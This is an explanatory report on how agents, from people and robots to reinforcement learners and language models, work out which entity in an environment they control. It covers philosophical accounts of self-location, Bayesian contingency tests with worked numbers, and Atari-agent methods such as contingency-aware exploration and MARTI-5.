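# How AI agents identify which entity in an environment is themselves

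## What an agent has to work out about itself

Self-identification is the task of working out which entity in an environment is the agent's avatar, the figure or object that the agent's actions move. Suppose a video game shows a walled room from above, with four identical red squares in it and an exit in one corner. One square obeys the player's arrow keys, and the other three move on their own. The player can see the whole room but does not know which key to press, because the route to the exit depends on which square they control. Each square is at first a candidate, meaning an entity that could, on the evidence so far, be the avatar. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) reports on 124 people who played simple games of this kind, in which they had to identify themselves among the candidates to play well.

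An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person at a keyboard, a robot, a program that plays games, or a language model that operates a computer. It has to work out which entity in its environment it controls. If it picks the wrong one, it can plan a good route for an entity it can't move.

An agent may have to answer three questions about itself that are easily confused. The first is self-identification, or "Which entity am I?" The player in the room of red squares faces this question, because the player knows where every candidate is but not which one to identify with. The second is self-localization, or "Where is that entity?", which an agent can take up only once it knows which entity to look for. A robot vacuum cleaner that someone has carried into another room faces this question, because it has only one body to move but has lost its place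 on the floor plan. The third, "Which of several copies am I?", comes up when more than one instance of the same model is running, each with its own context and tasks. Two copies of one language model reading a shared log of work may both know exactly which model they are and still be unable to tell which entries are their own.

### Why a complete map is not enough

Learning more about its environment is not enough for an agent to work out who it is. In *Précis of The Situated Self*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2011) compares the mind's model of the world to a map used by someone inside the mapped territory. However rich the map is, with moving objects, causes and effects, and people with histories, its user still needs the equivalent of a red dot marking their own position. On Ismael's account, such a model separates the way the world is from the user's situation, which it treats as a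 free parameter, a value that the rest of the model leaves open. The user has to fill in that value and keep updating it as things change.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an extreme example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god it is. Lewis suggested that this may be because they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. A player who looks down on four identical squares has much the same problem in a smaller world.

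The philosopher John Perry (1979) argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* that the missing piece is a special kind of belief. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to check his own cart only when he came to believe what he would put as "I am making a mess". No other description can replace the "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back in. Seeing the right person is not enough either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he could have pointed at his reflection without recognising himself, said truly that "he" was making a mess, and pushed the cart faster to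 catch up. Words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when, are indexicals, and Perry called them essential because the explanation fails without them. The same problem arises with place, since two lost campers may agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are. Perry's solution was to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers in the state that goes with "I am making a mess" will check their carts, although each believes that a different person is making the mess.

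Philosophers disagree about whether indexicals are essential to action. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that action does not in general require taking account of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to, and that the relations people must consider when they act are mostly of other kinds. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintained that there are some, at least in the sense he had meant. The dispute matters less than one might expect for building or testing an agent, because Perry's own conclusion was already about a state and the behaviour it leads to. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, sketch how to build an artificial agent that refers to itself. They also emphasise motivation, saying that an agent's mental token for itself must influence its actions in a particular way. An agent needs some internal state with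 the right connection to its own controls, and whether that state resembles the word "I" is secondary.

Philosophers usually call all of this "self-location", which can mislead. Perry in the supermarket had failed to locate himself among people, which is a failure of self-identification in this report's terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he was not wrong about the place or the time.

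### The avatar problem

In *The computational self*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist L. A. Paul describes a version of the difficulty that applies more directly to games and robots, called the avatar problem. A player has two kinds of information. The first comes from the inside and consists of what the scene looks like from the character's viewpoint and which buttons the player has just pressed. The second is a view from the outside, such as a figure on the screen or an arrow on a small map in the corner. The player solves the avatar problem by matching the two, and so treats one particular figure as the place from which to act. Paul proposes that people do the same away from the screen, matching what they perceive and what they feel of their own bodies to various third-person representations of themselves.

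Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) call this matching "centering". An agent centers itself when it orients itself in an environment and represents itself as an agent there. It re-centers when an unexpected problem makes it shift to a different position or framing. Zhou (2023) gives an example in *Reverse-engineering the Self*, a set of slides on that work. Someone wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room and feels about for the light switch. With the light on, they see the clock and realise that a meeting where they are the speaker is about to start without them. They are still in the same room, but they now have a different problem to solve, from a different position in the day.

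Paul and colleagues define "having a self" as the ability to center and re-center. This functional definition specifies what a system must be able to do and leaves open whether the system experiences anything. A reader who thinks a self involves more than this ability can still use the definition, because an experimenter can measure the ability.

### Observation, action, policy and reward

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a player named Alexei observes a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. An observation is what the agent receives at a given moment, like the image on Alexei's screen, and an action is what it sends back, like his input to the controller. A policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the task. Reinforcement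 learning is training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

The usual mathematical model that combines these terms is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the version that Zhou sets out, the world is in some state *s*. An action *a* leads to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent then receives an observation *z* with probability P(*z* | *s′*, *a*). Utility is the reward of a state minus the cost of the action. Since the agent does not see the state itself, it keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and revises that belief after each step:

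b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action would have led from each possible starting state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the predictions that fit what the agent just observed.

*Reverse-engineering the centered self* points out that POMDPs, as researchers ordinarily interpret them, don't mark any part of the state as the agent. It extends the model so that an agent first settles on a particular representation of itself and its world, then plans from there. The extension splits the state into two parts. In Zhou's summary, one covers which objects are where, and the other covers the question "where am I?"

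The game with the red squares shows why the split matters. The state is a pair (*w*, *i*), where *w* is the arrangement of the room and *i* is the number of the square that the player controls. The player can learn *w* from one look at the screen. But the image *z* would be the same whether the player were square 1 or square 4, so P(*z* | *w*, *i*) does not vary with *i*, and a belief that began at one quarter for each square stays there however long the player looks. The transition probabilities do vary with *i*, because the left arrow moves a different square in each case, so the player can learn *i* by acting.

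In a first-person view, where the camera sits on the avatar, the image depends on *i*, because each candidate would see the room from its own position. In practice this usually settles the question of identity, since the agent moves whatever carries the camera. The agent still has to work out where it is by matching the corridor and door it sees to a place on a map, which is called self-localization. *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (2025) concerns agents that navigate among others from a first-person view. These agents have to estimate the others' beliefs, but not which body is their own.

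A view from above reverses the difficulties. The agent can see every position, but it has to find out which one is its own. Many real setups mix the two views, as when a robot watches its own arm on a monitor or a person sees their own body from the outside, as in Perry's mirror example.

### Agents that are told and agents that must find out

In many tests for language models, the prompt identifies the agent. In *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to collect energy tokens on a grid and is told, "You are denoted by the letter 'A'". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows the model a whole maze from above, with a legend in which the letter A marks the agent's current position. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) gives the model the agent's starting coordinates, (5, 3), and the direction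 it faces, south. A model can still fail such tests by walking into walls or miscounting its steps, so a high score is evidence about planning and self-localization. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model could have found its avatar without the label.

In other environments, the agent starts without knowing which entity it controls. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* tests models in one such environment, a grid world where they have to reach a goal. People do this task in two steps. They first find out which figure is theirs, which is called self-orienting, and then steer it to the goal.

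*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, gives the agent no instructions or objective. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available inputs. It has to work out what the shapes represent and what the inputs do, and it cannot assume that it has an avatar. The public game FT09, for example, is a puzzle of coloured tiles in which small patterned tiles determine which of their neighbours must match a reference colour. The agent earns credit only for completed levels, and its score drops when it needs more actions than human players did, so a long search for itself can lower its score.

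### Why behaviour is the test

An agent shows that it has identified itself by what it does. *Building a robotic self* proposes an experiment in which a screen shows a robot three arms, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one of the three. The robot's sense of its own posture is too noisy to determine which arm is real, so it should raise a finger and watch which arm responds. If the hammer is over its own arm, the robot should remove it, and otherwise keep still. An observer can score the result from the movements alone.

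A language model can answer questions about itself correctly without having identified which entity it is. If it has read "You are denoted by the letter 'A'", it can correctly write "I am in the top row" by looking up the letter's position. It could also correctly state which square it controls and then choose moves that suit a different square. Perry's shopper likewise had true beliefs about the right person without realizing that he was that person.

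Reports about inner states are no more reliable. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, an anonymous workshop paper (2026), describes an experiment in which three open models reported on states resembling emotions after their internal activity had been altered. When the examples in the prompt came from the wrong source, the reports shifted towards the answers typical of that source. "I" also doesn't refer to the same thing for every model. The forum post *models differ in identity propensities* describes a test in which 15 models rated seven identities they might adopt in place of their own, and their preferences differed.

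In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) reviewed the evidence on agency, self-awareness and the understanding of other minds in systems such as language models, and found it "surprisingly inconclusive". Whether an agent steers the right square is a much narrower question that an experiment can settle.

Behaviour can also be misleading, because an agent can make the right moves without knowing which entity it is. With four candidates, an agent that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and if two squares are side by side, the same key presses may work for both. A fair test therefore places the candidates so that a wrong guess leads to visibly different moves, and repeats the trial with the avatar in a new position.

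## Finding oneself by acting and watching what moves

A player who faces several identical squares can press an arrow key and watch which one moves in that direction. One press is rarely enough, because another square may happen to move the same way, and in a noisy game the player's own square may fail to respond. The player has to weigh matches against misses to find a contingency, a dependable link between what they do and what they then observe. Bayesian inference is an exact way to do this. It gives each hypothesis a probability and revises that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

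### Scoring each candidate

Suppose that exactly one candidate is the avatar and that every candidate starts with the same weight. The agent takes an action *a* and sees each candidate *i* make some motion *mᵢ*. It then updates the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × P(mᵢ | a, i is me) / P(mᵢ | i is not me)

Dividing a candidate's weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability that it is the avatar.

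The hypothesis "I am square 3" assumes that the agent controls square 3 and that all the other squares move on their own. Its likelihood is a product with one factor for each square on the screen. The likelihood of "I am square 5" differs only in the factors for squares 3 and 5. If the agent divides both likelihoods by the probability of the whole scene with no avatar in it, the shared factors cancel, leaving only the ratio for each hypothesis's own square. This requires that the candidates move independently of one another once the agent's action is fixed.

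Suppose an agent must find its avatar among 8 squares that can each move in 4 directions. The avatar moves in the direction the agent presses 90% of the time and otherwise takes one of the other three. The other squares move at random, so each matches a press a quarter of the time. A match therefore multiplies a square's weight by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and a miss multiplies it by 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13. If only the avatar and one other square match the first press, the avatar's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.45. If only the avatar and a square that missed the first press match the second, it rises to about 0.93.

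| Candidate | Matches in two moves | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The avatar | 2 | 12.96 | 0.93 |
| Each of two others | 1 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Each of the remaining five | 0 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The player isn't always this lucky. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the seven others matches both presses, and if exactly one does, the avatar's probability stays just below one half. But the expected number of others that have matched every press falls by a factor of four with each move, to about 0.03 after four moves. The avatar can also miss a press and still be identified, because two matches more than make up for one miss.

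These numbers help to explain why people in *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* found their figure first and then steered it to the goal. At 0.45, a plan based on the likeliest square will start from the wrong place more often than not. At 0.93, it may be more efficient to head for the goal and keep watching, since each step also tests the guess about which figure is one's own.

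### Learning the probabilities

The agent in the example knows how often its avatar responds to its commands. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, showed how a robot can learn such rates itself. Their robot, Nico, had an upper body like a one-year-old child's and swept its arm to a random position about every five seconds. It registered only whether its motors were running and whether each object in view was moving. It compared three explanations for each object: it was inanimate and appeared to move only because of sensor noise or because someone dropped it, it was the robot's own body, or it was another animate agent.

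Nico, a robot, started with each probability of motion set to an implausible 0.5. After watching its arm for four minutes, it estimated that its own body moved 73% of the time when its motors were running and 11% of the time when they were idle. It estimated that inanimate objects moved 2% of the time. Nobody told Nico which object was its arm. It weighted each observation by its current probability that the object was itself, so its classifications and estimates improved together.

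The robot could not learn a model of other people in this way, because it had no access to their motor commands. Gold and Scassellati instead reused the robot's model of itself with the motor state hidden, and had the robot infer from a person's movements when that person was probably acting. Someone who juggles while the robot's arm is at rest then fits the "other" model up to almost seven times better than the "self" model (0.73 against 0.11). In all 20 repetitions of the experiment, the robot classified its mirror image as itself after one complete arm movement. It always classified the experimenter as another agent, whether they sat nearly still, drank water or juggled.

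### Choosing what to try

A good test is an action whose result should look different depending on which candidate the agent is. If the other objects are stationary, any movement will do. With the probabilities Nico learned, an object that moves while the motors run is about 36 times more likely to be the robot's body than an inanimate object, whereas an object that stays still while the motors are idle provides almost no evidence. If everything else keeps moving, the best test is to stop and see which candidate stops too. If two candidates remain and one has a wall on its left, pressing left should move the agent only if it is the other candidate. An agent can choose tests systematically by estimating how much uncertainty would remain after each possible action and weighing the reduction against the action's downsides.

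Repeating one action is risky because a guard who patrols to the left for ten steps will match ten presses of the left key. The factor of 3.6 applies only to a rival that chooses each move independently. Once the guard is walking left, another step left is almost certain whichever entity the agent is, so a match multiplies the odds that the agent is the guard by about 0.9, which lowers them slightly. An agent that treats the guard as a random mover will instead grow confident that it is the guard. The agent can avoid this mistake by varying its presses.

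Random motion by the other squares helps for the same reason. A square that moves at random has a three in four chance of not matching each press, so the player can soon rule it out. But a square that moves in a regular pattern can keep matching the presses of a player who also follows one.

### Delay, noise, reversed keys and changes of control

If the avatar responds one turn late, an agent that presses at random and compares each motion with its latest press will see the avatar match only a quarter of the time, like everything else. Nico's confidence dipped periodically in front of the mirror, probably because its motors needed a moment to reach a detectable speed. The robot in Stoytchev (2011), *Self-detection in robots*, learned its delay by making random rhythmic movements and estimating the characteristic time between its motor commands and the movements it saw. It later used that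 delay to sort what it saw into "self" and "other".

Noise weakens each observation. If the avatar in the example obeyed only half the time, a match would multiply its weight by 2 instead of 3.6, and if it obeyed a quarter of the time, nothing would distinguish it from the rest. *Developmental changes in action-outcome regularity perceptual sensitivity* (Nobusako, Wen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much noise children can tolerate. In the task, 200 children aged 5 to 16 moved a finger on a touchpad for ten seconds while three dots moved on a screen, then picked the dot they controlled. All three dots started, stopped and changed speed with the finger, but the target dot's direction blended the child's movement with a recording of someone else's. From the age of seven, the average child could pick the target two times in three when their own movement made up 44% to 60% of the blend, depending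 on the age group. The average five- or six-year-old would not have reached that level even with complete control.

In *Foraging for the self*, Perrykkad, Robinson and Hohwy (2022) gave adults a harder version, with 15 seconds to find which of four squares followed their mouse. Again, all the squares started and stopped with the mouse, so timing could not distinguish them. The controlled square strayed from the mouse's direction by up to about 70 degrees to either side. The others strayed in the same way from a heading that was already wrong. The error in that heading changed five times per trial, because people can adapt to a constant error and come to feel in control. Half the screen was "sand", where the disturbances had no pattern, and the other half was "water", where disturbances of the same size came in regular waves to the left and right. Someone who worked out the waves could allow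 for them, so some of what looks like noise may be a pattern that the agent has not learned yet.

In half of these trials, the participant controlled none of the squares. A Bayesian agent can allow for this by adding a hypothesis, "none of them", whose weight stays at 1 because it never predicts a contingency. In the example of eight squares, adding this hypothesis with the same starting weight as the others lowers the avatar's probability after two moves from 0.93 to 0.86.

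Reversed controls mislead an agent more than noise does. If the left key moves the avatar right, an agent that expects the usual layout will count a miss on almost every horizontal press and reject its own avatar with growing confidence. It can avoid this by assuming that any key might stand for any direction. The first press then provides no evidence, because every motion fits some layout. When the agent presses the same key again, a candidate that repeats its earlier motion gains a factor of about 3.3, and one that moves differently drops to about a quarter of its weight. The agent is now testing whether a candidate responds consistently, without having to predict how. Nobusako and colleagues argue that people detect regularity in this way, separately from the precise predictions that guide a skilled movement. They cite infants of 9 to 12 weeks, who lack the precise models needed to aim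 a movement but still kick more when their ankle is linked to an overhead bar so that kicking has a visible effect.

Control may also pass from one entity to another in the middle of a game. In the example, each move typically shifts the odds between the avatar and a random rival by a factor of about 8.5. If control switches after ten moves, the agent needs about ten more to cancel the odds it has built up in favor of the old avatar. If the agent instead allows a 2% chance, before each move, that control has just passed to one of the other seven squares, it never rules any of them out. It then catches up about three moves after a switch, though it can never be quite certain which square it controls.

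People seem to have separate abilities for finding control and for noticing its loss. According to *Control over self and others' face*, someone using a familiar mouse assumes they have control and notices only errors, whereas someone handling an unfamiliar object explores to find out whether they have any. *Perception and control* measured people's sensitivity to gaining and losing control, and found that the sense of control affected their performance in a motor-learning task differently in the two cases.

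### When something else does exactly what the agent does

Imagine that one of the other squares is a double, which receives the same command as the avatar on every move. Let *f*(*m* | *a*) be the probability that an obedient square makes motion *m* after command *a*, and let *a′* be the double's command. For squares 1 and 2, the two hypotheses give

P(m₁, m₂ | I am 1) = f(m₁ | a) × f(m₂ | a′)

P(m₁, m₂ | I am 2) = f(m₂ | a) × f(m₁ | a′)

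When *a′* always equals *a*, the two products are equal, so their ratio stays at 1 however many moves the agent makes. The agent can rule out the other six squares, but its odds between these two will stay where they started. If those odds were even, each square will have a probability of one half once the other six are ruled out.

Most imitation is imperfect. In the table below, the double copies the agent's command on some share of the moves and chooses at random on the rest. The factors compare the hypothesis that the agent is the avatar with the hypothesis that it is the double, and the last column gives roughly how many moves it takes for the odds between them to reach 100 to 1.

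| Share of moves copied | Factor for a match | Factor for a miss | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.57 | 0.24 | 7 or 8 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 0.61 | 120 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | never enough |

An agent can distinguish itself from identical copies by privately choosing its actions at random. Two copies of a program that receive the same screen as input and follow the same fixed rule will always press the same keys. If each copy draws its next key at random, they agree only one time in four, which is the case in the top row of the table. The draws have to be independent, since two random number generators that start from the same seed produce the same sequence. Each copy also has to store its own draw so that it can compare it with the screen.

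An agent that chooses its keys privately can also detect an imitator that copies what it sees. The imitator can't know the next key in advance, so it always moves after the avatar does. An agent that knows the delay between its own keypress and the avatar's movement can tell the two apart.

They don't help with a square wired to the same keys, because that square receives every choice the moment the agent makes it. But the agent then controls both squares, so there may be no single answer to which one it is. A mirror produces the same situation. Nico classified both its physical arm and the arm's reflection as "self", and its model of motion could not separate them.

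### Deciding which problem one is in

All of these calculations assume that the correct answer is on the agent's list of hypotheses. *Reverse-engineering the centered self*, by Paul and colleagues, presents a model in which the agent must also choose the list. The model builds on their ePOMDP, which extends the POMDP, the standard model of decisions under partial observation. An ePOMDP agent centers itself before it plans.

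The "e" stands for "enriched" in Zhou's slides on the 2023 version, which list what the extension adds. An ePOMDP separates the agent's state from the world's and sorts the world's contents into classes of entities, which constrain what can happen, what the agent can observe and do, and what outcomes are worth. A model of perception replaces the arbitrary observation function of the standard POMDP, and the agent can represent itself from both the inside and the outside. A physics engine can predict what happens next. Actions form a hierarchy, and utilities may account for harm, intention and morality. In the game of eight squares, "I am square 4, the arrow keys work normally and I have to reach the exit" would be one such problem, specified fully enough for the agent to plan.

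A meta-ePOMDP agent chooses among problems of this kind. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model, meaning that it has beliefs at two levels, about what is true within a problem and about which problem it faces. In a scheme like this, the upper level follows the same rule as the lower one:

P(problem | evidence) ∝ P(problem) × P(evidence | problem)

According to Zhou, the agent switches models when its current ePOMDP no longer matches the world in some substantive way. This re-centering is more than a minor refinement, such as going from 0.45 to 0.93 on one square in the squares game. Suppose instead that the player has made ten moves and no square has matched more than five of them. An avatar that obeys nine times in ten would do that badly in fewer than two of a thousand runs, so the player most likely has the wrong model. The keys may be reversed, the response may come late, or the player may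 control nothing on the screen.

*Reverse-engineering the centered self* tests such agents on two suites of "centering games". The models account for features of agent-centered problem solving that alternative models miss, especially the difficulty of navigating the space of possible problem representations. On this account, a person can be slow at an easy game because they have not yet worked out which game it is. This space grows quickly. In the squares example, 8 candidates, 24 ways of assigning four keys to four directions and three possible delays already give 576 combinations. Zhou notes that the additional structure may make the framework computationally hard to implement. An agent searching all these combinations would need a way to try the plausible ones first.

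### Appearance, labels, position and memory

An agent usually has evidence besides contingency. It can add other cues to the same calculation, as unequal starting weights or as additional factors, and so make a good guess before it moves.

An agent can use position on the screen as a cue, since many games keep the avatar near the middle. If it gives the central square a probability of one half and is wrong, a single typical move cancels the error. A label such as "you are the blue square" usually deserves more trust. If the agent trusts the label at 99.9% and it is false, the true avatar will become as probable as the blue square after about four moves. The agent can recover from a false label unless it gave that label a probability of exactly 1.

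*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents built on vision-language models, which take in images and text, can identify their own bodies. The agent sees a room in first person and has to go to the cube that matches its own body's colour, which it can see in a mirror. In one condition, false text contradicts the reflection, to test whether the agent trusts what it sees over what it has read. In another, the agent has to work out which reflection its own actions move.

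Appearance can be a weak cue for identifying oneself. *No self-advantage in recognizing photographs of one's own hand* recounts an early experiment by Nielsen, who led people to believe they were watching their own hand draw when it was sometimes the experimenter's. When the experimenter's hand drifted off course, they made large errors and then invented reasons for them. They expected to see their own hand, and neither the hand's appearance nor the conflict with what they felt made them notice the substitution.

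*Robot in the mirror* (2020) distinguishes robots that learn what their hand and arm look like from robots that use the correlation between their motor signals and visual motion. Gold and Scassellati suggest that a robot can first use this correlation to find which parts of the image are itself, then learn what those parts look like. It can then recognise itself while motionless, at least until its appearance changes or something identical comes into view.

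A person's style of movement offers some evidence even without live control. In *Individual differences and motor planning influence self-recognition of actions*, people tried to recognise their own recorded movements on stick figures. They were right 38% of the time for actions they had performed in imitation of another figure and 23% of the time for actions they had only watched, compared with 25% for guessing. Performing the actions seems to have helped in a way that watching did not, but an agent that relied on this cue alone would still be wrong more often than right.

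An agent can use its memory of which entity it was before. A player who was the red square on the last level will reasonably start by assuming they are red again. A language model in a long conversation needs to keep track of its assigned role, and may start to take on its partner's, a failure known as role drift. Detecting contingency also depends on memory, because the agent has to remember which keys it pressed to compare them with the motion on the screen.

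## How reinforcement learners discover what they control

A reinforcement learner can play a video game well without working out which figure it controls. In the Atari 2600 game Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. The player always controls the chicken on the left, and the same joystick movement always sends it up the screen. A neural network can learn from the score alone to move up when it sees some arrangements of pixels and to wait when it sees others. In the notation of the first section, the state is a pair (*w*, *i*), where *i* is the entity that the agent controls. If *i* is the same in every game, a policy that maps images straight to actions can play perfectly without representing *i*.

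This stops working once *i* varies. In the game with identical red squares, the best move for the same image may be "left" if the player is one square and "right" if the player is another. The network would have to work out which square it controls by comparing recent images with the keys it pressed, then remember this for the rest of the level. Atari learners often receive only the last four frames and no record of their key presses, so they lack half the evidence they need. Training then favours the behaviour that does best on average across all the squares.

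### Shortcuts and self-finding games

Trained agents rely on whatever stays constant in a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Agents learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and they play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agents' choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be attending to everything that mattered.

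The same group altered 17 Atari games, mostly by recolouring objects or making the game easier, and every type of agent they tested scored significantly lower. In a study with 128 participants, people adapted far better after practising the original game for only 10 to 15 minutes. A network that depends on the opponent's usual behaviour may well also depend on its own avatar's usual colour and starting position, although the alterations were not designed to give the player a different avatar.

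*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* uses games to test directly whether players can find their own avatar. People played nearly optimally, but well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks, were far from optimal. These algorithms can learn much more complex video games, so their difficulty here comes from having to find the avatar rather than from the games' complexity.

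The comparison is somewhat unequal, because people bring years of experience of moving things on screens and expect one of the figures to be theirs, while an algorithm of this kind usually starts with no such expectation. The result is good evidence that skill at ordinary games doesn't automatically bring the ability to self-orient. It is weaker evidence about what a learner with a memory could do after practising on thousands of games with changing avatars.

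### Finding the pixels that depend on the next action

Researchers had begun building the distinction into Atari agents more than a decade earlier. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the contingent region of a screen as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on what the agent does next:

C(h) = { (x, y) : for some actions a and a′, the pixel at (x, y) after h and a differs from the pixel after h and a′ }

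Here *h* is the history of the game so far. Because Atari games are deterministic and an emulator can save and reload them, a program can measure this region exactly. It saves the game, tries one action, records the next screen, then reloads and does the same with another action. In Freeway, the chicken's pixels will differ between the two screens, while the cars will be in the same places.

An agent in the middle of a game can't keep reloading, so Bellemare and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patch of screen is contingent from the colours in a 21 by 21 pixel square around it, in the current and previous frames. A Bayesian filter then turned these predictions into a running estimate of the avatar's position, on the assumption that the avatar has one location and moves smoothly. The agent combined that position with its ordinary description of the screen, so it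 could learn different values for a car in the same place depending on where the avatar was.

They tested this on 46 games they had not used to design the method. With one set of basic features, knowing the avatar's position significantly raised scores in 17 games and lowered them in 7. With another set, it raised scores in 22 and lowered them in 6. The remaining games showed no clear difference.

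These methods can fail because an agent's actions also affect things other than itself. In Asterix, the agent's actions also changed the icons showing how many lives were left, and the filter could track the avatar only roughly until one life remained. Missiles also count as contingent. In side-scrolling and first-person games, much of the screen shifts whenever the player moves, so the contingent region does not pick out a figure.

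Bellemare and colleagues also tried a version that learned without reloading. It modelled how likely each pixel was to change after each action, and called a pixel contingent if those predictions differed by more than a threshold. The best threshold varied between games (0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider), so they settled on 4. This version improved on only one of the two feature sets.

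### Predicting the action from two frames

In a later method, a network infers which action was taken between two successive frames, instead of predicting how an action will change the screen. In Freeway, the chicken's movement helps with this inference and the cars' movement doesn't, because the agent controls only the chicken. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* to train a network to locate its avatar without labels.

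Their network divides the screen into a grid of 9 by 9 cells. For each cell (*i*, *j*), one part of the network looks at the cell's contents and how they changed, and produces a score *e*(*i*, *j*) for every possible action. Another part gives the cell a weight α(*i*, *j*), and the weights add up to 1. The network's guess combines the scores:

P(action | two frames) = softmax( Σ α(i, j) × e(i, j) )

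The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The agent can compare its guess with the action it took and correct the network after every step. Because the guesses improve when the weight is on cells that reveal the action, the weight moves towards the avatar. The agent uses the cell with the largest weight as its estimate of the avatar's position, and this estimate was typically one or two cells off.

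Choi and colleagues used that position to encourage exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid hazards to fetch a key before scoring anything, so an agent that acts at random almost never receives a reward. Their agent received a bonus of 1/√*n* for reaching a situation for the *n*th time. It defined a situation by the avatar's cell, an estimate of which room it was in, and the score so far, so a flickering background didn't count as a new situation.

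The effect on this game was very large. The table gives scores in Montezuma's Revenge with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| A2C | 13 |
| A2C with a bonus for unfamiliar images | 412 |
| A2C with a bonus based on the learned position | 6,635 |
| A2C with a bonus based on the true position | 6,600 |
| PPO | 29 |
| PPO with a bonus based on the learned position | 11,618 |

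The last result was among the best known in 2018 but is now mainly of historical interest. The avatar's position doesn't fully explain it, because the bonus also used the room and the score. In this game, the learned position worked as well as the true one, which the researchers read from the game's memory, so a rough estimate of the avatar's position can be enough. In Private Eye, however, the agent scored 5,316 with learned information and 24,296 with the true position.

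The method has trouble when actions have no visible effect. A character in Montezuma's Revenge can't change course in the middle of a jump, so the two frames don't show which key the agent pressed. Choi and colleagues added a training term that spreads the weight out when the action is unpredictable. The position error also rose when the agent entered a new room and fell again as the network learned what the room looked like.

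The network also has trouble telling identical candidates apart, because it computes the weight α from the current frame alone. It uses the actions to learn what the avatar looks like, then finds the avatar by its appearance, so four identical red squares in similar surroundings would get about the same weight. The scores *e* could separate them if the agent used them to check which square's motion best fits the key it has just pressed, much as in the Bayesian account of the previous section, but the method doesn't do this. The classifier from 2012 has a similar problem, because its input contains no record of the agent's actions. Both methods learn over long training which kind of thing the agent controls, but self-orienting requires finding out which individual it controls in the current game.

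### MARTI-5

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, present an agent that makes separating itself from the world an explicit step. The agent has no neural network. It plays Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, without seeing the screen, and begins with no information about which bytes describe its own state. It takes the 10% of values that change most, about a dozen, as candidates. For each candidate *w*, it measures how much knowing the previous action *a* helps to predict the next value:

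PMI = log₂ [ P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) ]

After several thousand predictions, the agent keeps a candidate if its average pointwise mutual information (PMI) is at least 1 bit, which roughly means that knowing the action doubles the probability of the right prediction. In Pong, the position of the agent's own paddle should pass and the opponent's should fail. The agent uses only the candidates that pass to choose its actions. One set of modules predicts the best overall situation to reach next, and another chooses the action most likely to bring the agent's own value to what it would be in that situation.

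A fixed threshold makes the test sensitive to noise. In the previous section's example, the agent had four keys, and the avatar responded correctly to 90% of key presses. If the agent pressed all four keys equally often, the avatar would average about 1.4 bits. If the avatar responded correctly only half the time, it would average about 0.2 bits, and the agent would discard its own avatar. The test can also produce false positives, since a byte that stored the last key pressed would pass easily.

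After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points and scored 50 at Breakout. DQN, the deep learning agent that made Atari a standard test, won at Pong by 20 and scored 168 at Breakout. The human figure that Pivovarov and Shumsky give for Pong is a loss by 3 points, which is better than MARTI-5's result, although they write that MARTI-5 beats average human performance in both games. Their previous version, which did not separate itself from the world, lost at Pong by 15.8 points, so the results modestly support the idea that the separation helps.

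The MARTI-5 paper argues that an Atari agent's body consists of a few bits of memory, and that nothing else in the input could plausibly be the self. This is its reply to an expected objection that picking out a few controllable numbers is "mere localization" and has little to do with a self. In this report's terms, MARTI-5 performs self-identification when it chooses the byte and self-localization when it reads the byte's value. But it makes the choice once, after thousands of steps, and would need to repeat the process if control passed to something else.

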